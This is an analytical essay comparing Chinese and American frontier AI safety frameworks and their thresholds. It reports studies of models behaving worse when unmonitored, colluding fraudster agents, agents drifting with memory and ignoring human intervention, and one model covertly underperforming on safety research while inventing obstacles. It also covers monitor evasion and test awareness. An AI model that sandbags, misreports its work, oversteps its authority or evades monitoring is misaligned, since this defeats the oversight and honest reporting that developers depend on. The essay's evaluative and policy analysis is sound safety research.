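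For the main experiment, the lab told each model that advancing its own capabilities was central to its purpose and that safety measures might hold it back. A label marked each conversation either as an evaluation, which developers would monitor, or as deployment, which they would not. Testers then tried to get harmful answers under both labels. If *U* is the percentage of attacks that succeed without monitoring and *M* the percentage that succeed with it, then

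safety = 1 − (*U* − *M*) / 100,

with a maximum of 1. A model crosses the yellow line if the gap is more than 20 points.

In multi-turn conversations, attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 13% of the time with monitoring and 35% without it. This 22-point gap gives a score of 0.78, which is in the yellow zone, although the lab states in its abstract that no model crossed the yellow line. The next largest gaps were 6 points, for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

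GPT-4o had an 18-point gap in the opposite direction, giving harmful answers more often when it was supposedly being monitored. A model trying to impress its evaluators would not do that, so fairly large gaps can evidently arise for other reasons. DeepSeek-R1 also had by far the largest gap when testers used single messages, so chance is a less likely explanation in its case.

In the other experiment, models judged the safety of answers that the lab presented as the models' own. The lab warned them that poor results during evaluation could delay the growth of their capabilities. It expected a deceptive model to rate more answers safe when monitored, but nearly all the models rated fewer safe. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rated 35.3% of the answers safe with monitoring and 62.0% without it.

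The lab's conclusion that current models do not suffer from this risk at all is too generous. Llama was more cautious when told that people were watching, and the same pattern counted against DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment. A difference of 27 points in either direction is a reason to investigate, but the lab's formula gives a perfect score for any difference in the "safe" direction.

### Collusion in a simulated social network

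To study collusion, the lab built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. Qwen 2.5 32B played all the ordinary users, and the model under test played the fraudsters. The fraudsters could post publicly, write to victims and consult each other in private. The simulation covered 28 types of fraud.

Fraudsters based on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the users, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part when the harmful intent was obvious. When the lab repeated the DeepSeek-R1 simulation without letting the fraudsters cooperate, the share of users cheated fell to 17%. This comparison is the most useful part of the experiment because it shows how much cooperation adds to what each agent can do alone.

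The experiment shows that testing one agent at a time can badly underestimate what a group can do. But the lab told the agents to commit fraud, so the experiment is closer to misuse than to loss of control, and it doesn't show that agents would secretly cooperate against their own operator.

### Misalignment that nobody intended

In the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the lab studied how such behaviour can develop without anyone intending it. It assigned no zones to these results.

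In one set of experiments, the lab studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. It fine-tuned four open-weight models on answers with errors in mathematics, programming or medicine, then tested their honesty with MASK and a second benchmark. All four became more dishonest. Subtle errors often did about as much damage as severe ones, and sometimes more.

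The lab also mixed faulty medical data into a clean training set. With 1% bad data, dishonesty rose less than with 50%, but it still rose by roughly 30 points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The lab measured these increases against the original models, not against models trained only on clean data, so the extra training may account for some of the rise.

Models that the lab trained on the conversations simulated biased users liked best also became less honest than models trained on normal users' preferences. A company that trains on customer satisfaction could therefore make its model more deceptive by accident, and a developer who tests for deception only before this kind of training may miss the change.

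#### Agents that drift as they learn

The lab uses the term "misevolution" for agents whose behaviour deteriorates as they store experiences and tools for later use. It tested eleven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. If refunds had always pleased customers, for example, an agent might start offering refunds it had no authority to give. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the responses were safe.

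| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 80% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 40% |

The figures show the share of unsafe responses before and after the agents could use their memory. Each field had only about ten cases, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 0% to 100% is hard to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did not get worse at all. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions cut GPT-5.2's share of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0%, lower than before it could use its memory. Its share in customer service stayed at 100%.

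In 25 cases, an agent built a tool for one task and could then reuse it for a more sensitive one. Depending on the model, the result was unsafe in 24% to 56% of these cases. In another 371 cases, the agent looked for existing code online and found a project containing malicious code. The agents went ahead 82% to 95% of the time. A reminder to treat outside code with suspicion cut that rate from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had no effect on Seed-OSS-36B.

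The lab classifies all of this as uncontrolled AI research, but that category fits poorly, since an agent that hands out refunds isn't doing research. The agent doesn't need a secret goal either, because it repeats what worked before. These tests measure a propensity that develops during use, so a developer can't detect it by testing a new model with an empty memory.

The last experiment was more reassuring. The lab let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file containing their basic instructions during that time. It then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with instructions hidden in web pages. All four resisted slightly or considerably better than before. The success rate of attacks on Qwen3-32B, for instance, fell from 53% to 33%. However, 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about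 safety awareness, so agents that read something else might have changed for the worse.

### Combining the warning signs

None of these results shows by itself how close a model is to escaping control. A deceptive model may be too weak to do damage, and a capable one may have no tendency to misbehave. Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, combine the signs in one number:

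loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*,

where *M* stands for misaligned motives such as self-preservation, *C* for the capability to cause harm, and *E* for the ability to evade monitoring. They measure the three factors with 29 tests, which include sabotage and sandbagging under *E*. Because the score is a product, it is low if any one factor is close to zero.

They then checked the score against 400 simulated cases in which models pursued harmful goals over many steps. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and a monitoring model did not notice. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini had a higher failure rate because it was better at avoiding detection.

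The correlation is promising, but with only 13 models the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95. The score also predicts behaviour in other simulations, but some of these involve the same traits used to calculate it, so nobody knows yet how well it predicts failures outside the laboratory. Two models with the same score can also differ in important ways. Factors of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.064, and so do three factors of 0.4. The developer of the first model depends almost entirely on its monitoring and should worry about anything that weakens it.

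*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese benchmark, comes closer to testing whether people can still intervene. Its evaluation of 22 models for the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance found that models acting as agents tended to fixate on their goal and disregard commands from people trying to intervene. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was also less safe than the ordinary version on several measures.

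### The American lines

American companies use "AI research" more literally than Shanghai AI Lab does. They worry that AI, whatever its motives, could speed up its own development until people can no longer keep up.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls this category AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it produces the fivefold speed-up in model improvement described earlier, or if it is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. These thresholds all measure capability. OpenAI lists sandbagging, undermining safeguards and replication only as research categories.

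Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, had a threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is still based on capability, but its published Risk Reports assess risk more broadly. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic and METR both frame these risks in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Means corresponds to capability and motive to propensity, while opportunity depends on what the company lets the model do.

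The third version of Google DeepMind's framework has levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, and separate ones for misalignment. A model reaches the lower misalignment level when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors what the model writes. The company merged the two areas in April 2026, which makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to interfere with that research.

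Meta's treatment of loss of control also covers internal use. This matters for automated AI research, most of which takes place inside companies, often with models the public cannot use.

| Line | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shanghai, dishonesty | Propensity, under pressure |
| Shanghai, sandbagging | Capability, because the tester asks for it |
| Shanghai, uncontrolled AI research | Propensity to behave differently when unmonitored |
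| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Capability |
| Anthropic, AI research | Capability; the Risk Reports also consider propensity |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | Capability to undermine control |
| Meta, loss of control | An outcome, which would usually require both |

The American thresholds thus mostly measure what a model could do, while two of the three Shanghai yellow lines measure what it tends to do. Developers need both kinds. A capability threshold is safer when nobody can be sure of a model's motives, because it applies even to a model that has always behaved well. A propensity threshold can expose a bad training method in a weaker model before the same method produces a dangerous one.

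### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when they were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

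The drop was associated with ethical doubts. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble many people, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. An open refusal also leaves people in control, because they can argue with the refusal, change the task or give the task to someone else. Covert underperformance takes that choice away, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

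This behaviour fits the definitions of deception and sabotage well, because the model misled its users about the quality of its work and the work suffered. It fits the Shanghai definition of sandbagging less well, because the model was apparently not trying to hide its abilities or avoid oversight.

Whether this result crosses a Shanghai yellow line depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a proportion. The closest match is the line for uncontrolled AI research, which compares behaviour in two settings. The 6-point gap gives a safety score of 0.94, well inside the green zone. As a proportion, the model completed 37.5% fewer items, which would give a score of about 0.63, in the yellow zone. The lab's method uses points. Because the starting level was only 16%, the gap could never exceed 16 points, so GPT-6 Astra would have stayed green even if it had failed every safety task.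 The line was designed for a different test, but this example shows that a fixed number of points is a poor way to detect sabotage of difficult work.

Crossing the Shanghai red lines requires real-world harm or AI research beyond human control, and nothing OpenAI reported amounts to either. TC260's framework 3.0 describes models that hide their real abilities, but sets no threshold.

OpenAI's self-improvement levels measure how much a model speeds up research, so they do not cover a model that does research badly on purpose. Such a model would look further from the threshold than it is. Anthropic's threshold has the same problem, although a finding of deliberately poor research would be important evidence about the model's motives in a Risk Report. Meta's framework would cover the behaviour only if there were a route from poor research to a catastrophic outcome.

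Google DeepMind's misalignment levels come closest. The model acted covertly and monitors mostly failed to catch it, which is evidence of stealth. It is uncertain whether the model could *significantly* undermine human control. Spoiling a few coding tasks would not do that, but spoiling a large share of a company's safety research over several months might. A cautious assessor would find this hard to rule out, and the level requires only that the company cannot rule it out.

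As these frameworks are worded, GPT-6 Astra arguably crosses one line but does not clearly cross any. This is a gap in the frameworks, because the behaviour is serious. A company that relied on a model with this bias would get 1.6 times as many completed items in capabilities research as in comparable safety research. Its capabilities would advance faster than its safety without anyone having decided this, contrary to the balanced progress that the AI-45° Law calls for.

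A better yellow line would cover any covert, repeatable drop in work quality that depends on the work's purpose. It should measure the drop proportionally, require enough tasks to rule out chance, and treat open refusal separately.

### When a model knows it is being tested

In any test of propensity, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. TC260's framework 3.0 cites reports of models that noticed a test and changed their behaviour. If this is common, a good result may be weak evidence of how the model will behave in actual use.

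Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is honest if deceptive models usually recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of models are deceptive, that honest models pass 95% of the time, and that deceptive models pass 95% of the time when they recognise the test but 30% of the time when they don't. If deceptive models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 3%. If they recognise it nine times out of ten, a pass lowers that probability only to about 9%.

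One reply is that failures are still informative. If a model lies, ignores instructions or sabotages its work even when it may well suspect it is being tested, developers have a reason to act. Such suspicion therefore weakens the bad results in the Shanghai reports less than the good ones, as long as the test itself is sound. The exception is a model that treats an obvious test as a game and behaves worse than it would in real use.

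Researchers can also test the effect of awareness directly, as Shanghai AI Lab did by telling models whether they were being monitored. This works only if the models believe what they are told. A model that suspected both settings were tests would behave the same way in each and get a perfect score. The lab's labels were quite artificial, and today's models are much more capable than those it tested, so a small difference in behavior between the two settings would now be weak evidence of honesty.

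Huang and colleagues count situational awareness towards a model's ability to evade monitoring, so a model that is good at recognising its circumstances gets a worse score. This prevents awareness from being mistaken for good behaviour. It may also penalise a harmless model, but the score multiplies its factors together, which limits the penalty if the model's other factors are low.

The most convincing reply is to look at real work too. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra included both what staff had seen the model do and its results on the matched tasks. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during training, which is harder to dismiss than a single result. Evidence from real work is still incomplete, because the monitors mostly missed the problem and staff can check only a small part of what a model does.

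Test awareness is therefore a strong objection to using tests to show that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to using them as an alarm. Tests are still suitable for yellow lines, but the green zone has a serious problem, because a developer who routinely deploys a model after it passes a propensity test is relying on the kind of result that test awareness makes least trustworthy. For capable models, a green rating should also depend on limits that hold even if the model is deceptive, such as narrow permissions and independent checks of its work.

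## What must happen when a line is crossed, and whether developers comply

A developer whose model does badly on a safety test can add safeguards, limit who may use the model, guard its weights more closely, withhold the release or stop training. These steps protect against different risks. Withholding a release keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, but it does little to stop the model from sabotaging research within the company, where staff and agents may still use it. Guarding the weights becomes urgent as soon as a dangerous model exists, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

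### What each framework requires

Shanghai framework 2.0 requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment in the yellow zone. In the red zone, it requires developers to suspend development or deployment until the risk has come down. Because of the "or", a developer that keeps a red-zone model off the market but continues to train it has arguably complied, even if the danger is loss of control and the risk comes from training. The developer also judges for itself when the risk is low enough to resume, since Shanghai AI Lab has no power over the companies that adopt its framework.

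OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates release from training more clearly. Version 2 requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, recommends removing this override power.

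Anthropic's 2025 policy included a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. It specified which kinds of attacker the company had to keep away from the model's weights, and it required access controls, monitoring and testers who try to break the model's defences (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under these rules. The reviewers for the 2026 index credit the company's newer policy with a Responsible Scaling Officer, outside checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its Risk Reports.

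In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols to keep the model from reaching the critical level without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company has since effectively voided this commitment, and it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop developing a critical-risk model. Reviewers for the institute's index think Meta has also retreated from its commitment to pause, and criticise its framework for giving the board no power over deployment.

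| Document | Strongest response | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Suspend development or deployment | The developer that adopts it | The developer also judges when to resume |
| TC260 emergency guideline (2025) | Suspend the service, retrain the model | The service provider | Applies after an incident, not a test |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Consider a pause | Company leadership | Depends partly on competitors |
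| OpenAI, version 2 | Halt development of a Critical model | Leadership, with advice | May lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Hold a release until safeguards are adequate | Internal governance bodies | No firm promise to pause |
| Meta, version 2 | Hold a high-risk release until the risk is moderate | Executives | No board power over deployment |

The frameworks say less about who must be told when a model crosses a threshold. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when this happens. Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. California's law requires companies to report incidents, but a model can cross a capability threshold without an incident occurring.

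### Pausing when competitors do not

Anthropic originally promised to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer for the index thinks this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

OpenAI's exception is more precise. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

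The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may achieve very little. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already on sale, one more adds little danger, and the company that stopped loses revenue, researchers and influence on the rules. The argument against them is that every company can use another's conduct to justify weakening its own safeguards. Conditions like OpenAI's prevent careful companies from lowering each other's safeguards, but the least careful company still determines how far the others can go. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and three companies with similar models stood at 90, 70 and 40. Under these conditions, the first two could come down to just above 40 but no further. If the third then cut its safeguards to 20 to save money, both could follow, unless they judged that the overall risk would rise too much.

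In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each statement makes a pause conditional on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None of the statements defines what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would rule on disputes. American companies have therefore made their restraint depend partly on Chinese developers, and nobody can verify that a Chinese developer has stopped at an agreed line until that developer has accepted such a line.

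### TC260's emergency guideline

TC260 has also published a guideline for emergencies, which is more concrete than its framework. It adopted the guideline on 15 September 2025, the day it released framework 2.0. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* explains that the guideline supports the CAC's Interim Measures and is meant mainly for companies that provide generative AI services.

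The guideline sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Concordia AI groups them under harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. A provider grades each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. For example, misinformation on a scale that threatens national security falls in the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data falls in the second highest.

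The company is supposed to prepare by forming a response team, setting rules for escalation and holding drills. While the service is running, the company should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it should classify the incident, activate its plan, contain the damage and notify the regulator. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. Afterwards, the company should audit its response and update its tests and training.

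All of these steps start only after an incident. A test result has not yet harmed anyone, so the grading factors barely apply to it, however alarming it is. Concordia AI also notes that the guideline mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse. In a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, the victim would have a cyberattack to report, but the developer would find little guidance on what to do with a model that had escaped from a test.

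Since 1 November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report network security incidents under new CAC measures. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) explains that the measures cover software defects and failures as well as attacks. The deadline for some incidents is four hours, compared with 24 hours in California and 72 in New York. But the measures apply only to events that harm networks, systems or data, so they don't cover a dangerous capability that a developer finds in its own laboratory.

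Concordia AI defends the guideline as a foundation, arguing that its procedures and reporting channels could later be used for more severe risks. This is plausible, because a team that has practised suspending a chatbot will probably be quicker to suspend an agent.

### What American companies have done after bad results

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", 28 September). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

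This is good evidence that test results can stop a release, but the Preparedness Framework's thresholds did not require OpenAI to stop this one, since version 2 has no High or Critical level for deception or for exceeding authority. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that misleads them. Since the decision was at OpenAI's discretion, the company could more easily decide differently next time than if a published rule had required it.

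OpenAI continued development after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol", it reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may therefore have been roughly the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In "Managing frontier AI risk", also from November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

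The Critical rating for cybersecurity is a harder test of compliance. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and has released both. Under version 2, it could continue only if it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It may well have done so, but outsiders would need to see those controls, and evidence that they work, to tell whether crossing the line changed anything OpenAI did beyond how it labeled the model.

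Governments can also intervene without using the frameworks. Anthropic had judged its Claude Fable 5 model safe enough to sell. The US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days of its release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Which Chinese developers have a framework

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.AI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety frameworks in June 2026. Neither did the French company Mistral, so the gap was not limited to Chinese companies. The institute's index did not cover Moonshot or ByteDance. It is less certain what any of the five Chinese companies has adopted since then, and a company may have a policy that it keeps internal or shares only with its regulator.

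**Z.AI** has come closest. It was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and the index credits it with some meaningful procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models used internally. In August it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to allow for safety evaluations. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.AI said it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring protect only the hosted version. In November three of its staff helped write the open-weight companion, under which developers should withhold a red model, but their contribution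 does not commit Z.AI to following it.

**Moonshot** said it had reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October 2026, to carry out cyberattacks, and it planned to publish the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Reducing a capability suits an open model better than monitoring does, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the reduced version. But if Moonshot only trained the model not to use its knowledge of cyberattacks, rather than removing that knowledge, other people can reverse the change. An older Kimi model had little of this ability in Shanghai AI Lab's tests of February 2026. It scored 0.063 out of 1 on PACEbench, against 0.335 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*.

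**ByteDance** has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed, its model-building group. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as finding, generating and cleaning data, setting standards and evaluating quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department gives safety more senior representation in the company, but the description doesn't mention thresholds or a power to stop a release.

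**DeepSeek** has worked on reward hacking, in which agents score well without really doing the task, according to an October brief by AI Safety in China. Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* that urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. Concordia AI's summary of the article also lists Fu Hongyu of Alibaba as an author. DeepSeek got an F for its safety framework in the index.

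**Alibaba** divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team. The Future of Life Institute found it more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The reviewers thought the company "properly addressed" an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission. Alibaba Cloud also helped draft TC260's safety standard for generative AI.

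Joint pledges partly fill the gap. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that CAICT planned to put the revised industry commitments into practice through disclosure and testing with the signatories. Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026, according to Concordia AI. A shared pledge helps set expectations, but it cannot specify who at Alibaba or ByteDance would decide to hold back a particular model.

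The index's reviewers call Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek's habit of deferring to government guidance "complete passivity" towards the most severe risks. The best reply is that a company which must pass a state security assessment before launch has less need to publish its own rules than one that regulates itself. This is a good answer for content and privacy, which the assessment covers, but a weak one for weapons and loss of control, where the official rules still give developers little to follow.

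### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. It took its standard from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

By that standard, a framework should first set how much risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair each warning sign with a required safeguard. To use invented figures, if a model can guide a novice through 60% of a dangerous procedure, fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its refusals may succeed. The company should be able to explain why meeting the 1% target keeps the risk below its limit, and it should promise to pause if it can't meet that target.

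Stelling and colleagues turned this into 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. They scored twelve companies on each criterion, giving a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%.

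| Area | Median score | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |

No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. On loss of control, most companies described open research instead of safeguards they would apply. They also tended to write that they "may consider" a pause, without making clear who would make the final decision.

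Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, for example by appointing a risk officer, a role only Anthropic had documented in some form. But their risk analysis would be poor even if they combined their best practices, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a company could raise its score by writing more promises. The texts have changed since they were scored, and Anthropic's and Meta's have changed a great deal.

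None of the twelve developers was Chinese. The study covered companies that had published a framework, and the twelve on METR's list are from the United States, Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Shanghai framework 1.0 already existed, but it was not a company's policy for its own models. The low scores therefore don't show how Chinese companies would compare.

### Do similar texts show similar caution?

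The Chinese and American documents worry about many of the same things, sometimes in the same words. One might conclude that their authors, and the developers in both countries, are about equally careful. The argument needs five premises:

1. The framework names the risk.
2. Someone could measure whether a model has crossed the line.
3. Someone does measure it.
4. Crossing the line changes a decision.
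5. Outsiders can check the result and the response.

Similar caution follows only if all five hold to a similar degree on both sides.

| Framework | Named | Measurable | Measured | Changes a decision | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 3.0 | Yes | No | Related tests only | Not established | Hardly |
| Shanghai 2.0 | Yes | Partly | Under version 1.0 | Not established | Partly |
| Open-weight companion | Except loss of control | Partly | Not established | Perhaps, at Z.AI | Partly |
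| Anthropic | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, for safeguards | Partly |
| OpenAI | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, but outside its thresholds | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not established | Weakly |
| Meta | Except manipulation | Partly, with some numbers | Yes | Not established | Weakly |

#### Naming and measuring the risk

Similar texts are good evidence for the first premise but for little else. TC260's list is the broadest. OpenAI's tracked categories do not include loss of control as such, but its Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for it. The companion's omission matters less if developers use the companion together with Shanghai framework 2.0, as intended.

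TC260's framework 3.0 fails on measurement because its grades have no numbers. It is fair for a national document to state principles and leave the figures to technical standards, and TC260 does write such standards. Its priorities for 2026 include the classification and grading of AI applications, according to Concordia AI. But a developer with a model to assess today cannot use a standard that is still in preparation.

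Shanghai AI Lab does better than most American companies here, at least for its yellow lines, because it published numerical limits for dishonesty, sandbagging and self-replication. Several American thresholds depend on words like "significantly". The companies can reply that a number nobody can justify gives false comfort, and the lab's faulty sandbagging formula supports them, but publishing a number lets others find the fault. The American texts also contain some numbers. Meta gives success rates for its cyber tests, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's newer document defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths.

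#### Who does the testing

American companies test their own models before release, when the results can still affect their decisions, but they have an incentive to find the models safe. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the models it reviewed. These controlled experiments compare what people can do with and without a model, and would provide the most direct evidence on thresholds defined by how much a model helps a novice. Some would be dangerous to run in full, but companies could use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

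The Chinese testers mostly work outside the companies, so their results are more independent but usually come later. Shanghai AI Lab tests models that are already available. CAICT published its ratings of fifteen Chinese coding models in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new scope. CAICT tests against its own benchmark, so even complete results would not show whether a model complied with TC260's framework.

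Independent results need checking too. According to the project page for the lab's February report, every model failed against real defences, but in its table of results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 scored a third of the points on the defended tasks.

#### Whether a result changes a decision

In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, but their developers had already released them. The framework calls for controlled deployment in that zone, which was no longer possible for the models with open weights. The lab designed the framework for developers to use before release and can't be blamed if they didn't, but for these open-weight models, crossing the line could not have its intended effect.

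Chinese developers appear to respond to known dangers. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI found that the risk scores of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons rose early and then fell, while those of the GPT and Claude models stayed low. Better safeguards most likely explain the fall. By May 2026, though, AI Safety in China reported that safety against loss of control had stagnated even as safeguards against misuse improved.

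American developers have the stronger record on this point because OpenAI withheld a finished model and Anthropic has restricted one. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the evidence is mainly their written commitments.

#### What outsiders can check

The Chinese side has a better argument here than its lack of company frameworks suggests, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. In July 2026 the US government's standards institute tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking and to attempts to get past its refusals than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026). The institute also warned that people who run the model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI can download and test GPT-6.1 Astra, and its test results remain private.

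Outsiders can test a Chinese model and find that it is dangerous, but they still can't tell whether its developer knew, who approved the release or what test result would have stopped it. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so the results are hard to use to hold a company to account.

Outsiders can at least compare an American company's conduct with the promises in its framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The federal government has started a voluntary review of certain closed models for cyber risk, but the review does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

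Similar texts therefore show that people in both countries recognise similar dangers, but not that their companies are similarly cautious. The further premises needed for that conclusion are weaker on the Chinese side, mainly because so few companies there have said what they would do with a bad result. Nor is a company without a framework necessarily careless. Moonshot weakened its own model's hacking ability although no published threshold is known to have required it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour for which its framework sets no level.
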